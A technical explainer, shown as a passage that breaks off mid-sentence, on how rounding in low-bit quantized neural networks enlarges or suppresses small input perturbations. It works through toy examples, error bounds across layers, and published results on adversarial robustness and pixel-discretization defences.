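# How small input changes grow in low-bit neural networks, and what limits them

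## What is a low-bit network, and what does it mean for it to be sensitive?

A neural network is a chain of layers. Each layer multiplies its inputs by stored numbers called weights, adds up the products, and usually applies a simple nonlinear function. It then passes the results, called activations, to the next layer. Developers normally train networks with 16 or 32 bits for each number. A low-bit network stores its weights, and often its activations, in eight bits or fewer, so each number can take only 256 values at eight bits, 16 at four, or 4 at two. Replacing a number with the nearest allowed value is called quantization.

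Low-bit networks use less memory and computation. Going from 32 bits to 8 cuts memory by a factor of 4 and the computation needed for matrix multiplication by a factor of 16, according to *A White Paper on Neural Network Quantization* (Nagel, Amjad and colleagues, 2021). *Mixed-Precision Quantization for Language Models* (Rakka, Fournarakis and colleagues, 2025) reports that Gemma 3, an open Google language model with 27 billion parameters, needs 54 GB of GPU memory in 16-bit form and 14.1 GB in 4-bit form. Low-precision inference is now the default way to deploy a network, according to *Depth Laws for the Precision Floor of Trained Neural Networks* (Tarawneh, 2026).

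Rounding puts a small error into almost every number, but this often does little harm on ordinary inputs. The concern is that a slight change to the input, such as camera noise or a few pixels altered on purpose, can push an intermediate value from just below a rounding threshold to just above it. Later layers can then enlarge the jump. Researchers disagree about whether low-bit networks are easier to disturb than the networks they came from, partly because they use the word "sensitive" for different quantities.

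### The quantizer

Most low-bit networks use a uniform quantizer, whose levels are evenly spaced. The distance between neighbouring levels is the step size, which *Quantizing deep convolutional networks for efficient inference* (2018) writes as Δ; other papers write s and speak of the scale factor. With b bits there are 2^b levels, numbered from 0. Quantizing a number x takes one line, and turning the integer code n back into an ordinary number takes another:

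n = clamp(round(x/Δ) + z, 0, 2^b − 1)

x̂ = Δ · (n − z)

The "clamp" function sets values below 0 to 0 and values above 2^b − 1 to 2^b − 1, and z is the zero point, the integer code that represents the real number zero.

For example, a network might use three bits to represent activations from 0 to 6. This range is realistic, since *Defensive Quantization* (Lin, Gan and Han, 2019) works with networks whose layers end in ReLU6, which clips activations to that range. Three bits give eight levels with seven gaps between them, so Δ = 6/7, or about 0.857. The allowed values are 0, 0.857, 1.714, 2.571, 3.429, 4.286, 5.143 and 6, and z = 0 because the range starts at zero. An activation of 2.0 gives 2.0/0.857 = 2.33, which rounds to code 2 and is decoded as 1.714.

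The zero point matters when the range includes negative numbers. For a range from −2 to 5 at three bits, Δ = 1 and z = 2, so code 2 stands for exactly zero. Networks contain many exact zeros, such as the padding around the edge of an image, and z allows them to be represented without error.

Rounding moves a value inside the range by at most Δ/2, which is 0.429 in the 3-bit example. Tarawneh treats this rounding error as roughly uniform between −Δ/2 and Δ/2, which gives a root-mean-square error of Δ/√12, or 0.247 here. Clipping moves a value outside the range to the nearest end of it, so an input of 7.3 becomes 6, and this error has no upper limit. Widening the range avoids clipping but spaces the same eight levels further apart, which makes rounding errors larger.

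At low bit widths, whether a network works at all can depend on the choice of range. Nagel and colleagues quantized only the activations of ResNet-18, a standard image classifier, to 4 bits. When the range covered every value, accuracy on the ImageNet benchmark fell from 69.68% to 18.82%. Accuracy was 31.40% with ranges chosen to balance the two errors, and 59.07% when they also chose the last layer's range to keep the predicted probabilities close to the original ones.

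### Weights, activations and training

W4A8 means 4-bit weights and 8-bit activations, and W4A4 and W2A4 follow the same pattern. Weights do not depend on the input, so developers round them once, before deployment. The layer is still a continuous function of its input, but with slightly wrong coefficients. Activations change with the input, so the hardware has to round them on every run, which makes the layer a step function. A tiny change in its input may have no effect, or it may move a value by a whole step.

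There are two ways to make a low-bit network. Post-training quantization (PTQ) converts a finished network without full retraining, using at most a small calibration set to choose the ranges. Nagel and colleagues say this set usually has 500 to 1,000 unlabelled images, and their recipe lowers ResNet-18's accuracy by about one point at W4A8. PTQ works poorly when activations have four bits or fewer. Quantization-aware training (QAT) trains or fine-tunes the network with rounding simulated in the forward pass, so that the weights settle at values where rounding does less harm. Nagel and colleagues used it to keep ResNet-18's accuracy at 68.83% even at W4A4. But QAT needs labelled data and long training runs, which are often impractical for language models with billions of parameters. Rakka and colleagues report that PTQ remains the most widely used method for those models.

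QAT also has to get around a mathematical obstacle. Training follows derivatives, and a staircase is flat everywhere except at its jumps, so the derivative of rounding is zero almost everywhere and undefined at the remaining points. The usual way out is the straight-through estimator. The forward pass uses the rounded value, while the backward pass treats the derivative of the quantizer as 1 inside the range and 0 outside it. Lin and colleagues write the rounding step as

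y = x + stop_gradient[Quantize(x) − x]

where stop_gradient marks a quantity that the derivative calculation treats as a constant, so the derivative of y is 1 everywhere. In their networks the 0 outside the range comes from the ReLU6 just before the quantizer, which is flat there. In the 3-bit example, 2.0 goes forward as 1.714 with a gradient of 1, and 7.3 goes forward as 6 with a gradient of 0. The gradient is a convenient fiction. Attackers can use the same fiction, since many attacks also need a gradient to follow.

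### Measuring outputs and changing inputs

The last layer of a classifier produces logits, one raw score per class. In a language model, each possible next token is a class. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, Σ p log(p/q), measures how far a set of probabilities q is from a reference set p, and is zero when the two agree. The Lipschitz constant, or gain, of a function f is the largest factor by which f can stretch the distance between two inputs, which is the smallest k such that ‖f(x₁) − f(x₂)‖ ≤ k‖x₁ − x₂‖ for every pair of inputs.

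We write δ for a change to the input. Lin and colleagues regard random noise, with each pixel's change drawn uniformly between −ε and ε, as the weakest attack they test.

*RobustMQ* (2023), a benchmark for quantized models, groups natural corruptions into noise, blur, weather and digital effects. The damage varies widely between corruptions. Quantized ResNet-18 models lost about 76% of their robustness score on average under impulse noise (stray extreme pixels) and about 16% under a change of brightness. Domain shift occurs when the inputs as a whole drift away from the training data, because of a new camera or a change in the weather.

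An adversarial perturbation is a δ that somebody computes in order to cause an error. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM), the simplest common attack, moves every pixel by ε in whichever direction raises the network's loss:

x_adv = x + ε · sign(∇ₓL(x, y))

with L the loss and y the correct label. A typical ε is 8 on the 0-to-255 colour scale, which people can hardly see.

A result for one kind of δ may not hold for another. *Benchmarking the Robustness of Quantized Models* (2023) covers 3 attacks, 15 natural corruptions and 14 "systematic noises", such as differences in how software resizes an image. In those tests, lower-bit models did better against the attacks and worse against everything else.

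### Inherited sensitivity and the interaction term

Let f be the full-precision network, f_q its low-bit version, and e(x) = f_q(x) − f(x) the quantization error on the input x. Now perturb the input. Since f_q = f + e at both x and x + δ, subtraction gives

f_q(x+δ) − f_q(x) = [f(x+δ) − f(x)] + [e(x+δ) − e(x)]

The left side is the change in the low-bit network's output. The bracket containing f is the change that the same perturbation would cause in the full-precision network's output. The bracket containing e is the interaction term, the amount by which the perturbation changes the quantization error. The equation is exact, so any extra sensitivity caused by quantization must come from the interaction term.

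A one-number network is enough to see it work. Let f(x) = 1.3x, and let f_q round x to the nearest integer and multiply by 1.25. Move x from 1.4 to 1.6:

| | x = 1.4 | x = 1.6 | change |
|---|---|---|---|
| f(x) | 1.82 | 2.08 | 0.26 |
| f_q(x) | 1.25 | 2.50 | 1.25 |
| e(x) | −0.57 | 0.42 | 0.99 |

The low-bit output moves by 1.25, of which 0.26 is inherited and 0.99 is interaction. Almost all of the 0.99 comes from rounding the input. With the weight of 1.25 but no rounding, the output would have moved by 0.25 and the interaction term would have been −0.01. The Lipschitz constant of f is 1.3, but f_q has no finite Lipschitz constant. Moving its input from 1.499 to 1.501 changes its output by 625 times the change in input, and this ratio grows without limit as the move across the threshold gets smaller.

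The interaction term can also cancel the inherited movement completely. When x moves from 1.6 to 2.4, f rises by 1.04 but f_q stays at 2.5, so the interaction term is −1.04.

A large quantization error does not imply a large interaction term. If quantization added 5 to every logit, whatever the input, the error would be large but the interaction term would be zero. (The probabilities would not change either, because adding the same constant to every logit does not affect softmax.) Something a little like this happens in practice. Nagel and colleagues found that the accuracy of MobileNetV2, a small image classifier, fell from 71.72% to 0.12% in an 8-bit version. Subtracting an estimated constant shift from each channel of its layers was enough to raise accuracy to 52.02%. Much of the damage was a fixed offset, and a fixed offset in a layer's output does not affect that layer's interaction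 term.

Conversely, the interaction term can be large even when the error on clean inputs is small. At x = 0.96, the toy functions agree to within 0.002. When x decreases to 0.49, f falls by 0.611 and f_q falls by 1.25, so the interaction term is −0.639.

If the error stays below B at every input in a neighbourhood, the interaction term between any two of those inputs stays below 2B. *QEBVerif* (Zhang, Song and Sun, 2022) presents a tool that proves such bounds on the error. In its small worked example, a network with 4-bit weights and activations has a maximum error of 0.067 over a 3-by-3 grid of neighbouring inputs, so the interaction term there cannot exceed 0.134. With only the weights quantized, the maximum error falls to 0.044.

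Most papers on quantization don't measure the interaction term. Felicio (2026), in *How Divergence Becomes Decision Flips in Compressed Language Models*, compares 802 compressed or otherwise altered copies of 19 language models with the originals on the same text. The comparison uses KL divergence and the flip rate, which is the share of positions at which the top-ranked token changes. *Accuracy is Not All You Need* (2024) also counts flips, but defines them as answers that change from right to wrong or from wrong to right. Both papers measure e(x) without applying an input change δ. Tarawneh studies perturbations, but adds them to the weights and activations inside the network and looks for the noise level at which accuracy falls halfway to chance.

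Lin and colleagues perturb the input and compare how far activations move with and without rounding. This comes closer to measuring the interaction term, but comparing distances ignores direction. If the perturbation moves the output of f by (1, 0) and the output of f_q by (0, 1), both outputs move a distance of 1, but the interaction term is (−1, 1), which has length 1.41.

Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) make a much stronger claim in *Securing LLMs in the Wild*. They write that an adversarial perturbation "interacts constructively" with the quantization error at each layer, which here would mean that the interaction term reliably adds to the inherited movement. In the toy example, the interaction term can either add to that movement or reduce it, so this has to be an empirical claim about real networks. Huang and colleagues support it with citations and do not measure the interaction.

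Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *TTAQ*, come nearest to separating the two brackets, though they measure error rates instead of outputs. They ran ResNet-18 on ImageNet-C, a version of ImageNet with artificial corruptions, using EATA, a method that keeps adjusting the network as test images arrive. The full-precision network got 65.9% of the images wrong and the W2A4 version 78.12%, a gap of 12.22 points. On clean images the gap was already 10 points, more than four fifths of the total, which leaves 2.22 points for the shift and the low precision acting together. These figures need some caution because the other three low-bit rows of the same table are inconsistent (one prints 12.83 for the difference between 80.86 and 69.69, which is 11.17). Error rates are also averages, so images that only the low-bit network gets right can offset images that only the full-precision network gets right.

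## Does rounding remove a small perturbation or enlarge it?

Rounding can do either, depending on where a value lies between two thresholds and how far the perturbation moves it. In the earlier 3-bit example, with Δ = 0.857, the lowest threshold is at 0.429. Suppose a perturbation raises an activation by 0.05. If the activation starts at 0.10, it ends at 0.15. Both values round to 0, so the next layer receives no change. If it starts at 0.40, it crosses the threshold and ends at 0.45. The rounded value then jumps from 0 to 0.857, a change about 17 times as large as the original shift.

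This all-or-nothing behaviour shows up in whole networks. In *Impact of Low-bitwidth Quantization on the Adversarial Robustness for Embedded Neural Networks*, Bernhard, Moellic and Dutertre (2019) attacked image classifiers with ZOO, which estimates slopes without derivatives by nudging the input slightly in both directions and comparing the outputs. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, ZOO cut the full-precision network's accuracy to zero. Networks with 2-, 3- and 4-bit weights and activations kept 83%, 76% and 73%, but when only the weights had low precision, accuracy again fell to zero. Bernhard and colleagues' explanation is that rounded activations make the estimated slope either zero or enormous. The networks with low-bit activations were still not safe, since an attack that used straight-through gradients brought all three below 10%.

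### The average over many activations

A layer has thousands of activations at different distances from a threshold. If their positions within a step are evenly spread and they all shift by the same δ, the average effect follows from elementary algebra (this result is not taken from a paper).

Write |δ| = (k + f)Δ, where k is a whole number and f is between 0 and 1. A shift of 2.3 steps has k = 2 and f = 0.3. After rounding, a share 1 − f of the activations move by k steps and the remaining share f move by k + 1 steps. For a positive shift this gives

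mean change = Δ[(1 − f)k + f(k + 1)] = (k + f)Δ = δ

mean squared change = Δ²[(1 − f)k² + f(k + 1)²] = δ² + Δ²f(1 − f)

A negative shift works the same way with the signs reversed. So rounding preserves the average change and adds noise with variance Δ²f(1 − f). With Δ = 1:

| Shift | Root-mean-square change after rounding | Enlargement |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.316 | 3.16 times |
| 0.5 | 0.707 | 1.41 times |
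| 1.5 | 1.58 | 1.05 times |

In the first row, nine activations out of ten don't move and the tenth moves by a full step. Since f(1 − f) is never negative, rounding can't reduce the root-mean-square change under this assumption. For shifts below one step, the mean square change is Δ|δ|, so the relative enlargement increases as the shift gets smaller. For example, a shift of 0.01 steps becomes a root-mean-square change of 0.1 steps, which is ten times larger.

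Whether rounding enlarges a small perturbation depends on the measure. The average absolute change is still exactly |δ|, because the many zeros balance the few large jumps. The mean squared change grows, because squaring gives the jumps more weight.

The next layer's weighted sum partly averages out the noise that rounding adds. Suppose the layer adds up 100 activations with weights of +1 or −1, each activation shifts by 0.1 steps, and their positions within a step are independent. If an attacker has matched the sign of every shift to its weight, the sum moves by 10 without rounding. With rounding, it still moves by 10 on average, with a standard deviation of √(100 × 0.09) = 3. The root-mean-square movement is then 10.4, which is only 4% larger than without rounding.

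If the signs of the shifts are random, averaging doesn't reduce the enlargement. The sum typically moves by 1 without rounding and by 3.16 with it, the same enlargement as for a single activation. Rounding therefore adds little to a perturbation aligned with the weights, and doesn't stop it. It adds proportionally more to random noise, which has a much smaller effect before rounding.

### A measurement after the first layer

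Lin and colleagues measured the effect of one rounding step in a real network. They took 128 random test images from CIFAR-10, made adversarial versions with strengths from 1 to 8 on the 0-to-255 colour scale, and passed both through the first block of a Wide ResNet, a standard image classifier. The block consists of a convolution, batch normalization (which rescales each channel) and ReLU6. They then computed a normalized distance between the clean activations A and the perturbed activations A_adv,

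D = ‖A − A_adv‖ / ‖A‖

where ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of squares. They computed D once with the original activations and once after rounding both sets to 3 bits. Rounding reduced the distance for weak perturbations and increased it above a strength of about 3.

The increase agrees with the derivation, but the reduction seems to contradict it, because D uses squared changes. The denominator could explain part of this discrepancy, since rounding also changes ‖A‖. If every clean activation were just above 0.429, for example, rounding would nearly double it and halve D. But the clean activations are the same at every perturbation strength, so the denominator can only rescale the whole rounded curve. That can move the crossing point but can't explain why rounding becomes more harmful as the perturbation grows.

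An uneven spread of activations is the more likely explanation. ReLU6 sets every negative value to zero, so many activations are at zero or slightly above it, well below the first rounding threshold of 0.429. An activation that stays at zero after the perturbation adds nothing to either distance. One that moves from 0 to 0.1 adds to the unrounded distance but not to the rounded one, because both values round to zero. Rounding can therefore remove many small shifts at once, until the shifts are large enough to carry the whole group past the threshold.

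An invented layer shows that this is enough to produce a crossover. Let 95% of the activations lie evenly between 0 and 0.3, let the other 5% be spread evenly across the steps, and raise all of them by the same amount, with Δ = 0.857:

| Shift | Root-mean-square change after rounding | Ratio to the original shift |
|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 0.029 | 1.46 |
| 0.10 | 0.065 | 0.65 |
| 0.20 | 0.418 | 2.09 |

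Between 0.10 and 0.20 the layer behaves as Lin and colleagues' network did. At 0.10 none of the large group has reached the threshold, and at 0.20 almost a quarter of it has. At a shift of 0.02, in the first row, rounding enlarges the change again, because the few activations close to a threshold add more to it than rounding removes from all the others. As long as some activations lie arbitrarily close to a threshold, rounding always increases the root-mean-square size of a sufficiently small shift. The measurement started at a strength of 1, so it may have missed this region, or the real layer may have had almost no activations near its thresholds. A histogram of the activations would show whether it did.

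The value of 3 may differ in other low-bit networks. It is a perturbation strength in pixel units, and how far it shifts the activations depends on the first layer's weights. It also comes from only one layer at one bit width.

*On the Adversarial Robustness of Quantized Neural Networks* (2021) reports a different crossover, in how the precision of the weights affects the accuracy of the whole network. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, more precise weights gave higher accuracy against very weak attacks but lower accuracy above a "critical attack strength" of 0.01. Lin and colleagues instead found that rounding did worse against stronger attacks. The two results are compatible because rounding the weights creates no thresholds for the activations to cross.

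### When rounding error behaves like independent noise

Engineers often treat the rounding error as uniform noise that is independent of the value being rounded. *Statistical Theory of Quantization* (Widrow, Kollár and Liu, 1996) gives conditions that justify this, based on the characteristic function of the value x before rounding, Φ(u) = E[exp(iux)], the Fourier transform of its probability density. If the density has detail much finer than one step, Φ(u) is still far from zero at large u.

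- If Φ(u) is zero for all |u| above π/Δ, the distribution of the rounded values determines the original distribution completely.
- If Φ(u) is zero from just below 2π/Δ upwards, the rounded values still determine the original mean, variance and higher moments. The error is uniform, has mean square Δ²/12, and is uncorrelated with the value.
- The error is uniform if and only if Φ(u) is zero at every non-zero multiple of 2π/Δ. Widrow and colleagues credit this weaker condition to Sripad and Snyder.

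The third condition is the even-spread assumption in another form, because the rounding error is the position within the step with its sign reversed.

Gaussian values satisfy these conditions very nearly if their standard deviation is at least one step. For a Gaussian centred on zero, Φ(2π/Δ) is about 0.000000003 when the standard deviation equals Δ. It rises to 0.007 when the standard deviation is half a step and 0.29 when it is a quarter of a step, so the approximation fails quickly as the step gets coarser. Widrow and colleagues note that most other distributions need steps much smaller than their standard deviation. They also give the example of ages in the US population, whose distribution violates the first condition because it starts abruptly at zero.

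Activations after a ReLU have the same edge and also include many exact zeros. If a share p of the values are exactly zero, they contribute p to Φ(u) at every u, while the contribution of the other values, if they are smoothly distributed, fades as u grows. Φ therefore can't be zero at every multiple of 2π/Δ, however many bits the quantizer has. This is because an exact zero rounds to zero with no error, so the errors can't be uniform.

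Widrow and colleagues stress that even when the conditions hold, a given input always produces the same error, although input and error are uncorrelated. This matters for perturbations because the errors before and after a small shift are closely related. With evenly spread positions, the derivation above implies a correlation between them of 1 − 6f(1 − f), which is 0.46 for a shift of 0.1 steps and −0.5 for half a step. The correlation averages to zero over all f, so independent noise is a reasonable model for large shifts of varying size, but it exaggerates the damage from small ones. Drawing fresh noise before and after the shift would add a root-mean-square change of 0.41 steps even if the shift were zero.

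Adding a suitable random signal, called dither, before rounding makes the conditions hold for any input. But dither would remove the protection of activations near zero, because it would sometimes push them across the threshold.

The noise model is better established for weights. Zhou, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues (2017), in *Adaptive Quantization for Deep Neural Network*, use it to derive that the expected squared error of the weights quadruples with each bit removed. This gives the size of the quantization error but not the interaction term.

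### Rounding the image instead

The same operation can serve as a defence if it acts on the image. Xu, Evans and Qi (2017), in *Feature Squeezing*, reduce the colour depth of each pixel before the network receives it. With pixel values x between 0 and 1 and a depth of i bits, they compute

x̂ = round((2^i − 1)x) / (2^i − 1)

At one bit, this turns every pixel black or white, depending on which side of 0.5 it falls. MNIST suits this well because most of its pixels are already close to 0 or 1. A change of 0.30 in either direction has no effect on a pixel that starts below 0.20 or above 0.80. Against one version of the Carlini–Wagner attack, which searches for the smallest change that causes an error, one-bit colour raised accuracy from 0% to 100%. Accuracy on clean digits fell only from 99.43% to 99.33%. Against a version that alters a few pixels by almost their full range, accuracy stayed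 at 0%, as expected when the shifts are large enough to cross the threshold.

Photographs have pixels at every brightness, so the even-spread formula should fit them better. At four bits the step is 1/15, or 17 levels on the 0-to-255 scale. In the CIFAR-10 tests, FGSM changed almost every value by 0.016, about a quarter of a step. The formula predicts that rounding doubles the root-mean-square change, from 0.016 to 0.033, but accuracy under that attack rose slightly, from 15% to 21%.

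The gain was much larger against a Carlini–Wagner attack, from 0% to 84%. A plausible reason is that the attack relies on a precise pattern of small changes, which the rounding noise spoils. Rounding is unlikely to have helped by shrinking the perturbation, since it enlarges small changes when pixel values are evenly spread. Bernhard and colleagues propose a related explanation, the "quantization value shift", for why adversarial images made for one network often fail on a version with a different bit width. The second network may round the clean and perturbed values to the same level, which would remove the attack's effect.

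An attacker who knows about the rounding can aim for the thresholds. Xu and colleagues describe an image whose pixels are all either 0.49 or 0.51. It looks uniformly grey, but one-bit rounding can turn it into any black-and-white picture the attacker chooses. They use colour reduction to detect attacks, by checking whether the network's prediction changes when the image is rounded, but don't recommend it as a defence on its own. *Adversarial Example Defenses* (2017) confirms that an attacker who adapts to colour reduction can defeat it with small distortions.

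Chen, Wu and colleagues (2018), in *Towards Understanding Limitations of Pixel Discretization Against Adversarial Attacks*, tested how much protection is left against such an attacker. Their attack works much like the straight-through estimator, with a smooth substitute for the rounding in the backward pass. The networks had ordinary training on unrounded images:

| Dataset and number of levels | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under attack |
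|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 256 (no reduction) | 99.17% | 0.00% |
| MNIST, 2 | 98.76% | 75.39% |
| CIFAR-10, 256 (no reduction) | 95.01% | 4.20% |
| CIFAR-10, 16 | 92.71% | 6.72% |
| CIFAR-10, 8 | 83.66% | 9.12% |
| CIFAR-10, 2 | 38.30% | 18.05% |

The defence worked far better on MNIST than on CIFAR-10, even though the attacker could change each MNIST pixel by up to 0.3 of the full range and each CIFAR-10 value by only 2 levels out of 255.

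Chen and colleagues explain the difference by how the pixels cluster. Rounding protects an image if its pixels form tight groups, with gaps wide enough to hold the thresholds. The colours in a photograph leave few gaps, so many levels put a threshold close to almost every pixel, while few levels destroy the picture. Choosing the levels to fit the data didn't solve this. With 300 colours taken from the densest parts of the CIFAR-10 distribution, accuracy under attack was 7.60%. Retraining the network on rounded images helped more than their pessimistic conclusion suggests. With eight levels, accuracy was 92.27% on clean images and 28.13% under attack, though still only against changes of 2 levels in the original pixel values.

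Lin and colleagues start from the observation that colour reduction protects the image while rounding the hidden layers makes networks less robust. Their own tests give colour reduction less support. They combined 5-bit colour with a filter that smooths neighbouring pixels and tested this defence against FGSM. On CIFAR-10 it raised accuracy from 59% to 61% at strength 2 but lowered it from 39% to 35% at strength 8. On SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers, it lowered accuracy at all three strengths they tried. The contrast they set out to explain therefore holds for digits on a plain background but is doubtful for photographs.

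Where rounding does affect inputs and hidden activations differently, the difference comes from the size and position of the values. An attack limit, such as 8 levels per pixel, applies directly to the image, and a designer can choose a colour step much larger than the limit. No such limit applies to a hidden activation, which adds up the changes of many pixels. MNIST pixels also lie far from the one-bit threshold, whereas hidden activations, apart from those near zero, can lie anywhere. Lin and colleagues attribute the harm mainly to the perturbation growing in later layers until rounding enlarges it. But in their measurement after a single convolution, rounding began to enlarge the distance at an attack strength of 3, so it was already doing so in the first layer at the usual test strength of 8.

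## How does the error grow from layer to layer, and does depth make it worse?

In the worst case, every layer multiplies the error it receives and adds a new rounding error, so the total can grow exponentially with depth. The measured growth in trained networks is usually much slower, and in many architectures extra depth doesn't reduce the network's tolerance to noise. The worst case requires the errors from different layers to reinforce each other, which rarely happens by chance, although an attacker can partly cause this.

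### The worst case

Rounding has no finite Lipschitz constant, but there is still a limit to the damage that one rounding step can do. Rounding moves each of two values a and b by at most Δ/2, so

|Q(a) − Q(b)| ≤ |a − b| + Δ

Clipping can only bring two values closer together, so the inequality also holds outside the quantizer's range.

Now follow a clean input and a perturbed input through a low-bit network, and let e be the distance between their activations at some layer. If the next layer would have Lipschitz constant L without rounding, then

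e_next ≤ L·e + q

where q is the most that rounding can add. For a single activation q = Δ, and for n activations q = Δ√n, with distance measured as the square root of the sum of squares. Applying this to D layers in a row gives

e_D ≤ L^D·e₀ + q(1 + L + … + L^(D−1))

With a starting distance of 0.01 and q = 0.01, the limits are:

| L | After 10 layers | After 20 layers |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 1.71 | 99.7 |
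| 1 | 0.11 | 0.21 |
| 0.9 | 0.069 | 0.089 |

At L = 1.5, the original perturbation accounts for 0.58 of the 1.71 after ten layers, and accumulated rounding accounts for the other 1.13. At L = 0.9, only 0.003 of the original perturbation is left after ten layers, but rounding contributes 0.065. As more layers are added, the limit on the total error levels off at q/(1 − L) = 0.1. Layers that shrink every perturbation therefore make the input change fade, but each new layer still adds rounding error.

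A q of 0.01 is realistic for eight bits but not for four. If activations range from 0 to 6 and have a root-mean-square value of 2, q relative to the size of the signal is 0.012 at eight bits, 0.2 at four and 0.43 at three.

The limit is very loose for tiny perturbations. If e₀ = 0, the two inputs are identical and so are the outputs, but at L = 1.5 the formula still gives a limit of 1.13 after ten layers. This is because it includes a full step of rounding error for every activation in every layer, whereas a small shift moves only a few activations across a threshold.

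The same recursion applies to the quantization error, the distance between low-bit and full-precision activations on one input. Here e starts at zero and q is the error each layer adds. *LoopQ* (2026) derives this version for looped language models, which pass their activations through the same block several times.

### Replacing one layer at a time

A second derivation shows how much each layer contributes to the quantization error. Let H_k be a hybrid network whose first k layers are quantized and whose other layers have full precision. Then H₀ is the full-precision network f, H_D is the low-bit network f_q, and

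f_q − f = (H₁ − H₀) + (H₂ − H₁) + … + (H_D − H_(D−1))

because everything between the two ends cancels. The hybrids H_k and H_(k−1) differ only in layer k. If quantizing that layer adds an error of at most q_k, the later layers can multiply the error by at most the product of their Lipschitz constants. Adding up the layers gives

‖f_q(x) − f(x)‖ ≤ Σ q_k · L_(k+1) · … · L_D

The layers after k have full precision in both hybrids, so the jumps in the rounding function never enter the product. Yahyati, El Makkaoui and colleagues (2026) use this argument, with an extra term for rounded activations, in *When Bits Break Recourse*, which studies whether a change to an application that would reverse a model's decision still reverses it after quantization.

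With L = 1.5 and ten layers, an error of 0.01 in the first layer can grow to 0.38, while the same error in the last layer stays at 0.01. In *Ternary Residual Networks*, Kundu, Banerjee and colleagues (2017) conclude from a similar bound that early layers need the most precision. This is true only if the layers enlarge errors. With L = 0.9, the first layer's error shrinks to 0.004, and the last layer's error matters more. Their bound multiplies factors of the form O(1 + ε), where ε is the relative error in a layer's weights. The O hides a constant that can exceed 1 and has the same role as L, so the bound allows even a layer with exact weights to enlarge errors.

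An output error of length δ is harmless to a classifier if the correct class's score leads every other score by at least √2·δ, because the error can lower the correct score by 0.71δ and raise a rival's by the same amount. Kundu and colleagues give the required lead as δ, which is too small.

Many modern networks consist of residual blocks, which add their output to their input, h_next = h + F(h). If the branch F has Lipschitz constant K, the block can multiply an error by up to 1 + K. *Activation Sensitivity as a Unifying Principle for Post-Training Quantization* (2026) proves a corresponding bound that multiplies each block's error by the factors 1 + K of all later blocks. These factors are never below 1, so the bound can't shrink with depth. The proof requires the quantized branch to have a finite K, which is possible if only the weights are rounded.

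Even without amplification, rounding all the activations after every block can make the error grow in proportion to depth, as in the row for L = 1. *When Can Depth Replace Precision?* (2026) analyses error feedback, which keeps the accumulated error bounded by carrying the part lost in one rounding step over to the next.

*Divide and Conquer* (Elthakeb, Pilligundla and colleagues, 2019) uses a layer-by-layer error bound to justify a training method. The method splits a network into short sections and trains each quantized section to reproduce the full-precision activations, which keeps the error in each section small. With one-bit weights, the accuracy of ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10 rose from 73.38% to 90.52%, compared with 92.60% at full precision. This result shows that reducing the error section by section helps, but it doesn't show that real errors come close to the bound.

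### The error amplification effect

The term "error amplification effect" comes from research on full-precision networks. In *Defense against Adversarial Attacks Using High-Level Representation Guided Denoiser* (2017), Liao, Liang and colleagues trained a denoiser to clean up attacked photographs before they reached the image classifier Inception v3. At attack strength 16, the denoiser reduced the average distance from the original pixels from 0.0437 to 0.0164, but the classifier's accuracy fell slightly, from 14.4% to 13.8%.

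To find out why, they measured the relative change in the activations at each layer. The small perturbation left by the denoiser grew from layer to layer. At the top of the network it was almost as large as the change caused by the untreated attack, and much larger than the change caused by Gaussian noise. They then trained a denoiser to restore the original logits instead of the pixels. Accuracy rose to 69.2%, even though the denoised images were further from the originals, pixel by pixel, than the attacked images were, so the direction of the perturbation mattered more than its size. The attacks didn't take the denoiser into account, so this result doesn't show that the defence is secure.

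*Feature Denoising for Improving Adversarial Robustness* (2018) reports similar growth in ResNet-50, another image classifier, based on pictures of its activations.

Lin and colleagues applied the term to low-bit networks. They plotted a normalized distance at the input of each convolutional layer of VGG-16, an image classifier, at several bit widths. The distance increased with the layer index, and more steeply in networks with fewer bits. Perturbations also grow in full-precision networks, so the relevant result is the difference between bit widths.

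The plot's distance measure isn't entirely clear. The main text says it is the distance between clean and adversarial activations, but the caption calls it the "normalized difference of full-precision and low-precision activation", which could mean the quantization error on a single input. Both can grow with depth, but only the distance between clean and adversarial activations would show that low-bit networks are more sensitive to their input.

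*Improving Adversarial Robustness in Weight-quantized Neural Networks* (2020) changed the meaning again, using "quantization error amplification effect" for the growth of errors that come from rounding the weights, without any input perturbation. It uses the Lipschitz constant of ΔW, the difference between the rounded and the original weights, as an indicator. This constant bounds the new error that one layer adds, but how much that error grows depends on the gains of the layers after it.

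### Noise in every layer

Tarawneh studies the average case in a single-author preprint from September 2026, which other researchers have had little time to check. The preprint covers an unusually wide range of architectures, and he wrote down the main predictions before running the experiments.

He adds Gaussian noise to every weight matrix and to every set of activations that enters a matrix multiplication or convolution. Each of these arrays, or tensors, becomes

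x̃ = x + η · rms(x) · ξ

where rms(x) is the root-mean-square size of its entries and ξ is standard Gaussian noise. At η = 0.1, the noise is a tenth as large as a typical entry. The amplification G is the size of the resulting change in the output per unit of noise, in the limit of small η:

G = √(2 · KL) / η

KL is the average divergence between the original and the disturbed probabilities. The noise floor η_c is the noise level at which accuracy falls halfway from its normal value to chance. For a ten-class network with 90% accuracy, this is the level at which accuracy falls to 50%.

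When the noise is small, the change in the output is approximately a sum of one contribution from each tensor. The noise in different tensors is independent, so the products of different contributions average to zero and only the squares remain. If g_i is the amplification with noise in tensor i alone,

G² = g₁² + g₂² + …

If noise from every hidden layer reaches the output at the same relative size, each extra layer adds the same amount to G², so G² grows linearly with depth D and G grows like √D. In plain fully connected networks with 32 units per layer, G² grew roughly linearly, by 18.8 per layer, and G was proportional to D^0.55. Growth was much slower in wider networks. With a slightly different measure of G, the increase per layer fell from 2.05 at width 32 to 0.25 at width 128 and 0.03 at width 512.

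In a residual network with h_next = h + s·F(h), noise inside the branch F is multiplied by s before it joins the main signal. It therefore adds an amount proportional to s² to G²:

G² = G₀² + κs²D

where κ depends on the architecture and G₀ covers the tensors at the two ends of the network. If s = 1/√D, then s²D = 1 at every depth. A network with four times as many blocks has four times as many sources of noise, but each contributes a quarter as much to G².

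Tarawneh compared two kinds of residual network that are identical at 8 layers, where both have a noise floor of 0.38. At 64 layers, the floor fell to 0.20 with a fixed scale of 1/√8, but rose slightly to 0.41 with a scale of 1/√D, where D is the number of layers. Both kinds have skip connections, so the difference comes from the scaling.

### How well amplification predicts the noise floor

Across the trained architectures, the noise floor was approximately

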